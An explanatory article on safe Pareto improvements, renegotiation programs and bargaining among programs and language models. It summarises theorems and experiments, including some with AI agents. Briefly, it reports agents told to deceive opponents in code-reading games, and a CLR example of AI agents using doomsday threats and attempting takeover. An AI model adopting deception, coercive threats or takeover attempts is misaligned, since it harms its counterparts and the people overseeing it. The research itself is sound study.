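Each country decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. If both raise armies and demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. A country with an army can invade one that has none, so raising an army is better whatever the other country does. The two parliaments leave the decision to expert representatives, Alice and Bob. Nobody knows how they will settle which country demands the desert and which refrains, so war remains possible.

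The parliaments can improve on this without predicting what Alice and Bob will do. Each tells its representative not to raise an army, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as the war. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one. Alice and Bob then face the same strategic problem as before, except that neither has an army. If they would have gone to war, they now both make unarmed demands, which harms nobody. If Alice would have made a demand and Bob would have refrained, that still happens.

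Oesterheld and Conitzer call a change like this a safe Pareto improvement because it is certain to leave neither side worse off than the default. The argument assumes that the representatives never choose an action if another one is better whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games alike if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. The improvement can also be a program equilibrium. Each parliament submits a text that plays the modified game if the other text is identical and otherwise sends the army to demand the desert. Neither parliament gains by deviating if the default gives each at least its minmax payoff.

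This leaves a selection problem, because a game can have several safe Pareto improvements that the players rank differently. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention a lottery that replaces a war over territory and gives each side the same chance of winning as the war would have. If player 1 would have won the war with probability 70%, she will like that lottery, but player 2 may propose a fair coin instead. If the war is destructive enough, both players prefer either proposal to fighting.

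### A program that renegotiates

DiGiovanni and colleagues moved the idea into program games, where the players have beliefs about each other's programs and maximise their expected payoffs. Each player keeps the program they would have submitted anyway, as a default, and adds a clause for clashes. In the Scheduling Game, where slots 1, 2 and 3 are worth (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1) and a clash is worth (0, 0), player 1 might submit this:

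```
Default: always choose slot 1.
Proposal after a clash: slot 3.
IF the other program also has a default and a proposal
THEN work out what the two defaults would choose
     IF they clash and the two proposals are the same
     THEN choose the proposed slot
     ELSE choose the default's slot
ELSE run the default.
```

If player 2 submits the same program with slot 2 as his default, the defaults clash, the proposals match and the players meet in slot 3. Each gets 1 instead of 0.

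Player 1 seems to lose nothing by adding the clause. If player 2's program has no such clause, or proposes something else, her program follows its default as before. If the proposals match, she does at least as well as she would have in the clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that she never expects to lose by adding the clause, as long as she is certain that no program will punish her for it. That is, she must be certain that any program that doesn't renegotiate with hers will treat it exactly as it would treat her default alone.

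That condition excludes some familiar programs. The matching program punishes a copy of itself if a renegotiation clause has been added. In the Scheduling Game, player 1 insisted on slot 1 because she expected a program that gives way only to the exact text "always slot 1". If she adds a clause, the text changes, so that program chooses slot 2 and she gets 0 instead of 3. The result requires programs that respond to the default inside the clause rather than to the changed text.

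Even without punishment, the players face the same conflict again if each makes a single proposal. After a clash, player 1 would rather propose slot 1, and player 2 would rather propose slot 2. If they do, the proposals don't match and the clash stands.

### From single proposals to sets

A player can reduce this risk by listing many acceptable outcomes instead of one. Suppose the programs can also draw lotteries over the slots, so that (2, 1) is available as a coin toss between slots 1 and 3. After a clash, player 1's program accepts every outcome that gives player 2 at most 1, and player 2's program accepts every outcome that gives player 1 at most 1. The best outcome that both programs accept is (1, 1).

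Player 1 can still get her favourite slot after doing this. If player 2's program accepts everything, the overlap contains (3, 1), which is better for both players than anything else in her set, so she gets 3. She gets 1 against the stubborn program.

The programs also need a rule for choosing one outcome when the overlap contains several. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this rule a selection function and require it to pick an outcome that is efficient within the overlap. They argue that the players have no reason to disagree about which selection function to use, because they can reach any outcome they would get under one function by accepting only that outcome under another.

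The players must use the same selection function, just as users of matching programs must use the same programming language. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that each player could submit a program for every possible selection function. One player would then name a function and the other would confirm it. This takes some communication, but less than negotiating how to divide the pie.

Fixed sets are still not enough, because an outcome that helps against one opponent can hurt against another. Suppose player 1's program accepts only outcomes that give player 2 at most 0.8, perhaps to penalise him for what she considers an unfair demand. The best of these for her is (2.4, 0.8), where the players meet in slot 1 with probability 80% and otherwise don't meet. She wonders whether to accept (1, 1) as well:

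| Player 2's program accepts | Without (1, 1) | With (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| only outcomes that give him at least 1 and her at most 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| everything better than the clash | 2.4, 0.8 | 2.4, 0.8 or 1, 1 |

Accepting (1, 1) lets her avoid a clash in the first row. In the second row, it may lower her payoff by 1.4, because neither outcome is better for both players and the selection function could pick either. She wants to accept (1, 1) only from the stubborn program, so her set has to depend on the set that player 2's program would announce, which her program can read in his code.

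### The Pareto meet minimum

How far should a player's set extend? DiGiovanni and colleagues answer with the Pareto meet minimum. To find it, look at all the efficient outcomes and note the lowest payoff that each player gets in any of them:

m₁ = min u₁(a) and m₂ = min u₂(a), over all efficient outcomes a.

In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and the lotteries between them. Of these, slot 2 is worst for player 1 and slot 1 is worst for player 2, and each gets a payoff of 1 in their worst case. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (1, 1), which the players can achieve by meeting in slot 3.

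The guaranteed payoff is what each player would get by giving in completely to the other's favourite efficient outcome, which is why accepting it seems safe. If player 1 lets player 2 have 1 after a clash, player 2 gets no more by clashing than by giving in to her. If she let him have 1.5, he would have a reason to refuse slot 1 and hold out for the better fallback.

The theorem concerns players who widen their sets up to this point. Let a be the outcome that the two programs would otherwise reach, with or without renegotiation. Player 1's projection of a contains the outcomes that give player 2 exactly m₂, or what he gets in a if that is more, and give her at least m₁ and at least what she gets in a. She adds this projection to her set. The theorem assumes that she is certain of two things:

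1. Programs that never renegotiate treat hers as they would treat its default.
2. If she adds only her projection, player 2's program may accept some of the added outcomes too, but doesn't change its set in any other way.

If the overlap gains outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the selection function's original choice, the function's new choice must also be no worse for either player than the original.

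In a subjective equilibrium, each program is best given its owner's possibly mistaken beliefs. Under these assumptions, if a player gets less than the Pareto meet minimum in such an equilibrium, both players can add their projections, and the result is another subjective equilibrium with the same beliefs in which both get at least that minimum.

The proof compares player 1's old and new programs against each program that she thinks player 2 might submit.

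- If his program accepts none of the added outcomes, the overlap is the same as before and so is the result.
- If it accepts some of them and the programs already had an agreement, the added outcomes are at least as good for both players as that agreement. The selection function then can't make her worse off.
- If it accepts some of them and the programs had no agreement, they now agree on one of the added outcomes, which is at least as good for her as the clash.

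She therefore never loses by adding her projection, and by the same reasoning neither does player 2. When both players add their projections, the two always share a point. In the Scheduling Game, with a = (0, 0), player 1's projection runs from (1, 1) to (3, 1) and player 2's from (1, 1) to (1, 3), so they meet at (1, 1). If the programs would instead have reached (2.4, 0.8), the projections meet at (2.4, 1). Player 1 then keeps her payoff of 2.4, and player 2's rises from 0.8 to his minimum of 1.

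The proof shows only that adding the projection never hurts, so a player who expects it to make no difference could leave it out. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore also assume that indifferent players choose the larger set. The players need not share a standard of fairness or predict each other correctly. Yudkowsky's proposal for agents with conflicting standards has a similar result when everybody follows it but, unlike this one, comes with no proof that each agent would choose to.

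### Why the players may get no more than this

Once the players in the Scheduling Game have reached (1, 1), they could still both gain by tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2, which would give them 2 each on average. It seems they should be able to renegotiate again from (1, 1), and keep doing so until they can't both gain any more.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that this can fail for any number of rounds, even if every round brings an improvement. Suppose there are ten rounds, and player 1 thinks that by the last one player 2's program will almost certainly accept any outcome that gives her up to 2.9. She then needs to concede only 0.1 in total, so she raises the most she will accept for him from 1 to 1.1 in steps of 0.01. If he has the same expectations about her, he does the same. Both improve in every round and finish at (1.1, 1.1). With other beliefs they could finish even closer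 to (1, 1), so no guarantee above (1, 1) is possible under the same assumptions.

In 1994, the economist Matthew Rabin found the same floor for players who talk before they move. DiGiovanni and colleagues report that he proved players in bargaining problems get at least the Pareto meet minimum if they know each other's strategies, apart from any randomising. If we assume only that each player reasons well about what the other might do, they may get less. Renegotiation programs restore the floor for players with mistaken beliefs, but only if those beliefs rule out punishment.

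### What the guarantee is worth for the pie

For the pie of 100 units, the guarantee is worthless. Both (100, 0) and (0, 100) are efficient, so each player's lowest payoff in an efficient outcome is 0. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (0, 0), which is what the players get from a clash. If they demand 60 and 70, player 1's projection of the clash contains the outcomes that give player 2 nothing, and player 2's projection contains those that give player 1 nothing. The only outcome in both projections is (0, 0).

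The guarantee becomes useful when a clash is worse than surrender. Suppose a clash leads to a fight in which each player loses 20 units. Each would rather surrender the whole pie than fight, and renegotiation saves each of them 20 units. The guarantee is also useful when extreme splits are unavailable. If a law prevents either player from taking more than 70 units, the efficient splits run from (30, 70) to (70, 30), and each player is sure of at least 30.

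| Rules of the game | Result of a clash | Pareto meet minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Any split possible | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Any split possible, and a clash costs each player 20 | −20, −20 | 0, 0 |
| Nobody can take more than 90 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |
| Nobody can take more than 70 | 0, 0 | 30, 30 |
| Nobody can take more than 70, and a clash costs each player 20 | −20, −20 | 30, 30 |

Such a limit has to come from outside, because the Pareto meet minimum depends on which outcomes are possible. A player who resolves never to accept less than 30 doesn't make (20, 80) impossible.

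In the second row the players avoid the fight but still waste the pie. In a similar example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents negotiate over which values to build into a future AI system. Agent A demands a 50% share, while agent B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, both make the same demands and still fail to agree. But both also propose that after a failure each should attempt a takeover without doomsday devices, and because their proposals match, they do so.

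The players may do better than the guarantee if their sets are more generous. For instance, if each program accepts whatever its owner's standard of fairness allows the other side, the players reach the same split as under Armstrong's variant. But the theorem gives no reason to expect such sets. For the ordinary pie, its assumptions allow both players to demand the whole pie.

### Does the prospect of renegotiation raise demands?

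A safe Pareto improvement leaves no player worse off than they would have been without it, provided the players make the same demands. But they may make different demands if they expect a clash to do less harm. Economists call this moral hazard, and insurance is the usual example.

In the earlier gamble, player 1 thought that player 2's program would yield with probability 60% and otherwise demand 50. Suppose now that a clash costs each player 20 units. If no renegotiation is possible, demanding 90 brings her an average of only

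0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 20 = 46,

so she demands 50, which she gets either way. If she expects renegotiation to replace the fight with (0, 0), the average rises to 54 and she demands 90. Suppose player 2 reasons in the same way. Without renegotiation they would have split the pie (50, 50), and with it they get nothing.

A player who anticipates this will want some assurance before agreeing to renegotiate. In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two conditions that such a player might impose. Under participation independence, player 1 makes the same demand she would have made if player 2's program had not taken part in renegotiation. Under foreknowledge independence, she makes the same demand she would have made if she had known beforehand that the program would not take part.

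In the example, player 1's program demands 90 whether or not player 2's program renegotiates, so it meets the first condition. It fails the second, because player 1 would have demanded 50 if she had known that player 2 wouldn't renegotiate. When players submit programs simultaneously, renegotiation programs meet the first condition automatically, since player 1 can't adjust her choice to player 2's and the default's demand stays the same.

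The first condition, together with the belief assumptions, is enough for the theorem. It assures player 2 that he loses nothing by taking part once player 1 has chosen her program, but it doesn't stop her from choosing a more aggressive program in advance. The Center on Long-Term Risk leaves open whether agents would insist on the second condition, though some researchers consider it important. If player 1 meets it, preparing for renegotiation at least can't backfire when player 2's program turns out not to renegotiate. If she doesn't, and his program demands 50, her demand of 90 leads to the fight she would otherwise have avoided.

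### The fallback can invite exploitation

The assumption that nobody punishes a wider set has an intuitive defence. Player 1 can offer a fallback only to programs that don't respond to it by bargaining harder. If player 2's program does bargain harder in response, it doesn't get the fallback, so player 2 gains nothing.

But the published program offers the fallback to any program of the right form, without that restriction. The Center on Long-Term Risk now says the program needs reworking for this reason. In the Scheduling Game, suppose player 2 was going to accept slot 1 after a clash, because 1 is better than nothing. Once he knows that player 1's program will accept (1, 1), he can refuse slot 1 and still get 1. He loses nothing by refusing, and he gains if her program turns out to accept something better for him. The fallback therefore leaves player 1 with 1 instead of 3.

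The proposed repair is to make the offer conditional. Her program would work out what his program would have accepted if hers had no fallback, and would withhold the fallback if he had narrowed his set in response. The Center on Long-Term Risk says this looks straightforward but still needs a formal check. Each program must also verify how the other would have behaved in a situation that never arose. Full source code makes that possible in principle, but the partial access that real negotiators have may not.

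Another objection applies even to a conditional offer. Player 2 might not examine her program in detail, because a player who responds to details is easier to manipulate. He might check only whether her program renegotiates at all, and demand more if it does. The condition in her code would then have no effect on his demand.

The assumption that players submit their programs simultaneously may matter less. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work in which the core of the argument doesn't seem to depend on this assumption, but wants to check this more precisely. DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that if one player goes first, that player's decision to use a renegotiation program might reveal private information to the other.

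The Center on Long-Term Risk is also studying surrogate goals, which may not require anybody to verify hypothetical behaviour. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent gives its successor, so that anyone who wants to threaten the successor can threaten this goal instead of something the original agent cares about. The other side only needs to verify that the agent has made the change. Timing is a difficulty, because an agent that fixes its demands before adopting the surrogate goal sets them knowing that threats won't target what it cares about.

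The agenda's larger concern is that people or early AI systems could accidentally make renegotiation impossible. For example, developers might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks it likely, but not overwhelmingly so, that advanced AI systems will use safe Pareto improvements by default. It plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments that would rule out these improvements, and to write a case that AI companies should preserve the option of using them.

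### Improvements without readable code

Renegotiation programs require each side to read the other's code. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, ask what players can achieve with promises that an observer can check afterwards and a court could enforce. Their main device is a token game, in which the players promise to turn each combination of moves into particular actions in the real game, then write their moves on slips of paper and reveal them simultaneously.

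A version of Chicken in Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, shows how this works. Player 2 has an extra action, conceding, which leads to (8, 0) whatever player 1 does. He would never choose it by default, because swerving always gives him more. But the players can promise to use it and then share the 8 units:

| Moves on the slips | Original game | Token game |
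|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff v in the original game becomes 0.5v + 2.5 in the token game. Since this only rescales and shifts the payoffs, the players should make the same moves in both games, and no outcome is worse for either player in the token game. After two dares, they have to carry out a lottery in which each loses 2 on average, even though they could share 8 units at that point. If they avoided this loss, daring would become more attractive and the two games would no longer be equivalent.

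The pie doesn't allow such a token game. Both (60, 40) and (50, 50) are efficient, so the token game can't improve either of them and must leave both unchanged. If player 1's payoffs change from v to mv + c, then

60m + c = 60 and 50m + c = 50,

which gives m = 1 and c = 0. Her payoff from a clash therefore stays at 0. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove in the 2025 paper that no token game of this kind improves a two-player game if two different efficient payoff pairs can occur by default. In the pie game, letting the players destroy units or pay each other doesn't help, by the theorems in the 2026 paper.

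The obstacle disappears if the players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, as readable programs allow. They can then promise to replace the clash and no other outcome, and the 2025 paper shows that this works whenever some possible default outcome is inefficient. For the pie, however, every division is at least as good for both players as a clash, so they still face the selection problem.

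The players can also recover some of the pie by selling a security to an outsider before they bargain. Suppose their demands would clash one time in ten and otherwise add up to the whole pie of 100 units. The security pays its holder whatever the players would have lost in a clash. If they clash, they divide the pie anyway and hand all 100 units to the holder, so bargaining still brings each of them 0. The security pays 10 units on average. If an outsider buys it for 10 units and the players share the money equally, each has 5 more units in every outcome. A split of (60, 40) becomes (65, 45), and a clash becomes (5, 5).

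This guarantees the players more than the Pareto meet minimum does, and it doesn't affect their incentives because it adds the same amount to every outcome. But the players must not commit to aggressive demands before the sale, which would raise the price, and they must accept an equal division of the proceeds. They also must not learn anything about each other from the price, so a third party holds the money until they finish bargaining. The bettor must be unable to influence the bargaining, and takes an ordinary risk of losing.

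How often do players disagree about which improvement to adopt? Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 for the 2026 paper. They counted the games that had a safe Pareto improvement, and those in which both players could gain but had different favourites:

| Method | Games with an improvement | Games with conflicting favourites |
|---|---|---|
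| New goals for the representatives, as in the desert story | 6.4% | 0.2% |
| New goals and payments | 12.1% | 7.4% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Token game and payments | 46.3% | 8.4% |

When the players can pay each other, they can redistribute the gains, so both improvements and disagreements about them become more common. With token games and payments, only one player could gain in 33% of all games, so there is little to bargain over in those games.

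Random games are an easy test, since few of them set the players against each other as directly as dividing a pie does. The calculation also treats the remaining default outcomes as equally likely and assumes that both players know what each improvement is worth to the other. In a real negotiation, that value depends on how each player expects the default to turn out, so a player who wants a better deal has a reason to claim that the other side would have given in.

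## What have tests with programs and language models shown?

The theorems show which programs could keep a division stable, but not which programs anyone would write. Researchers began to study this question in late 2025 using large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which can read and write code. Nearly all the tests so far measure whether the players cooperate, and hardly any have them divide something.

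### Language models that write programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing whether models understand strategic code. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini got 88% right after they removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84% after they scrambled every name in the code. Models made more mistakes on programs that randomise. A program game is harder because the opponent's program also reads code.

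Next, agents all running on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, each agent submitted a Python program that received the other program's code and played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Before writing its next program, each agent could study the other's previous one. Some agents were told simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where that helped.

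The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The programs examined each other's code most in the first stage and far less after that. Instead, the agents adapted between stages, and a judge model classified only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's latest submission. The agents soon found that variants of tit for tat, which need only the history of play, worked nearly as well as any other strategy. It is hard to tell how much readable code contributed, because *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found that some language models cooperate most of the time in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing any code.

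Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used replicator dynamics, a simple model of evolution in which a type becomes more common if it earns more than the population average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, players collect coins on a grid, and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. The plain score maximisers always took over in this game. Both games test whether players avoid harming each other, not how they divide a surplus.

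*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers games in which the players receive identical or shared rewards, so they have nothing to divide. The researchers had o4-mini read one player's code, write a reply for the other player and revise it after test runs, and then the players swapped roles. The programs found the best outcome in three small coordination games, including one where both players get 11 for choosing the right pair of actions but lose 30 if one of them switches to a tempting alternative. In a grid game where two players must lift food together, the results stayed unstable.

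In this design, the model reads the other side's code while writing its program, but the finished program does not read anything. The players also take turns instead of submitting simultaneously. If they divided the pie this way, the split would depend entirely on whichever program came first.

### Seeing only part of the other program

Duclaux and colleagues used a fixed library of eight short programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, including some that always make the same move, some that simulate the opponent and some that search for proofs. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other loses 1.

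When the programs can read each other fully, the equilibria fall into three groups. Players always cooperate in the first and always defect in the second. The third contains a single symmetric equilibrium in which the players choose their programs at random, both cooperate with probability 11/18, and receive an average payoff of 1.5 each. Replicator dynamics led every simulated population to full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. With a library of ten programs, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation.

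The researchers then gave each program a probability for each opponent it might be facing, instead of the opponent's code. The program cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability at or above a chosen level of caution. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes, from 0 to 1.

At a caution level of 0.8, with signals based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. The transparency threshold for cooperation is lower for less cautious programs. At a caution level of 0.5 it is 0.14, or 0.07 if the signals are based on code similarity. Programs that require certainty need full transparency. Below the threshold, populations end in mutual defection, apart from a few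 narrow ranges where they cycle without settling.

The outcomes of two pairings in the library depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs, and the sharp threshold depends partly on the answer assumed by convention. If the opposite answer is correct, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

This result does not carry over to the pie game. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, the equilibrium outcomes without randomising are exactly those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection remains. The pie game keeps all 102 equilibria, including every efficient split, so hiding the code does not change the problem of selecting one.

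### Has anyone tested opposed preferences?

No published experiment appears to have had programs or language models read each other's code and then play the demand game. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) comes closest, with a simulation of Chicken that uses neither language models nor written programs.

Each player in the simulation learns by adjusting one number to raise its own payoff. Its probability of cooperating depends on its own number plus γ times the other player's, so γ measures how strongly each player responds to the other's inner workings. In Chicken, cooperating means swerving. Each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5.

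Suppose that both drivers swerve half the time. If player 1 becomes more likely to swerve, she loses 2 when player 2 swerves and gains 1 when he doesn't, so on average she loses at a rate of 0.5. But her change also makes him more likely to swerve, at γ times the rate. His swerving is worth 2 to her when she swerves and 5 when she doesn't, or 3.5 on average. She gains overall if

3.5γ > 0.5, or γ > 1/7.

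The same calculation gives a threshold of 3/7 for a standard Prisoner's Dilemma. Simulations from 20 random starting points closely matched these thresholds. But moving towards cooperation does not always mean moving towards an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with γ at 0.7, either player could gain about 1 by abandoning full cooperation.

Chicken does have opposed preferences, but Todorov and colleagues report only the players' average cooperation and combined payoff, which cannot show who gave way. If only one driver swerves, average cooperation is one half whichever driver it is. The combined payoff is 6 whether one driver swerves or both do. The players also start out almost identical and respond to each other equally strongly, so nothing in the set-up favours either of them.

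In most runs, the researchers fixed the strength of the response themselves. When the learners had to develop it from nothing, they did not reliably find it.

### How models divide a surplus without reading code

Affonso's experiments include the demand game, but the players see only the history of play. The study covers 25 models and 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. Anthropic's models demanded between 32% and 41% of the pie on average, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. In games between different models, average demands ranged from 32% to 51%. Two players who each demand 41% leave 18% of the pie unclaimed, and both get nothing if they each demand 51%.

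These demands had no clear relation to the models' cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. This is a reason not to treat the cooperation experiments as evidence about bargaining, since a model that cooperates reliably may still demand more than half. However, the averages don't show how often demands clashed, and the nine most capable models played only against fixed strategies, once for each combination of game and strategy.

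Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared 216 people with language models and a purpose-built statistical program. Groups of three traded coloured chips, and each player knew only their own valuations. In the three-colour version, GPT-4o captured 62% of the possible gains and people captured 59%. The statistical program, which asked for more than it offered and was often refused, captured 74% to 80% across the versions of the game.

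People and GPT-4o reached similar totals but traded differently. People tended to offer as many chips as they requested. The language models often offered more than they requested, sometimes five chips for one, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. Qian and colleagues warn that a tougher opponent could exploit this, but they never had members of different groups trade with each other. Both language models date from 2024, so current models may not make such generous offers.

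*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies commitments between two copies of a language model. The copies cross a board of coloured tiles and may need each other's chips to reach the goal. On half of the 80 boards, one player can finish alone and the other cannot. Without contracts, the players could only promise to supply chips for each other's moves, and they broke 32% of these promises on average across six models. When the game carried out contracts automatically, the joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

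On the unequal boards, these contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. The same models on the same boards also divided the gains quite differently depending on what they could write into the contract. When the players bargained over who would pay for which tiles, 49% of the contracts on unequal boards gave both sides the same number of tiles. When they bargained over points for finishing, only one player received any points from the other in 39% of cases.

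An enforced contract resembles a pair of matching programs, because both sides are bound to one text. But the players in this experiment talked and then wrote the text together, unlike players who submit programs separately. They accepted 86% of the contracts. Playing against a copy probably makes agreement easier too, since both sides have the same habits.

Models from different developers seem to have different expectations about shares, and some seem to give away more than they need to. They might not make the same demands if their code were readable, since readable code can reward aggressive commitments. Choosing a move is also a different task from writing a program that has to cover every opponent in advance.

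### A test that would bear on the theory

A useful test would collect programs for the demand game from many authors, including models from several developers and some human programmers, none of whom could see the others' work. Each author would write one program that can play either role, to earn as many units as possible against an unknown opponent, and would record a forecast of what the other programs will do. The researchers could add constant, yielding, matching, proof-based, simulation-based and renegotiation programs to the collection.

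*How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (2026) reports 98,833 games from two weeks of August 2026 in which agents divided a pot by alternating proposals, so collecting play on this scale is practical. But programs from such contests would need rewriting. The program in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) caps its demands at between 52% and 80% of the pot, based partly on what earlier players earned. That can work when the other side can accept or refuse, but if two such programs demanded their caps simultaneously, the demands would always total more than the pot.

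The researchers could then change one condition at a time:

| What to vary | What to compare | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Code hidden, partly visible or fully readable | Clashes and the size of demands | Whether readable code helps players agree or rewards aggressive commitments |
| Player 2 values units equally or by their square root | How widely the splits vary | Whether disagreement returns as a choice between fair-division rules |
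| Authors from the same model or different ones | Clashes within and between groups | Whether agents need to reason alike in order to agree |
| A clash pays 0 or costs each player 20 | Demands with and without renegotiation | Whether a softer fallback makes players demand more |

The test should count clashes and unclaimed units separately, because average payoffs alone can't distinguish them. Two players average 25 units each if both always demand 25, but also if they split the pie equally half the time and clash otherwise. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) shows one way to separate such measures in a game without readable code, where two players simultaneously assign each disk on a board to themselves or to the other. With k disks there are 2ᵏ equilibria in which nobody contests a disk, and the study counts both the equilibria that players miss and the payoff they lose.

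To identify miscoordination, the researchers should also run every text against a copy of itself and have a strong model search for a better reply. Suppose two texts each divide the whole pie with their own copy, and the search finds no better reply to either. If they clash with each other, their authors probably aimed for different equilibria. The forecasts would help explain the remaining clashes by showing whether an author misjudged the opponents or replied badly to the ones they expected.

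Pairing each of 100 programs with every other in both roles would give 9,900 results. These would not be independent, because a single program that never concedes would affect 198 of them. The first submissions matter most, since authors who have seen earlier results may learn a convention that strangers would not share.

Tennenholtz's theorem allows every division of the pie, so no split in such a test could refute it. It would be more informative to measure how often the programs clash. If strangers' programs almost never clashed on the square-root pie once they could read each other's code, DiGiovanni's doubts about coordination would look overstated. If they kept clashing with each other but agreed with their own copies, better access to code would not solve the problem.
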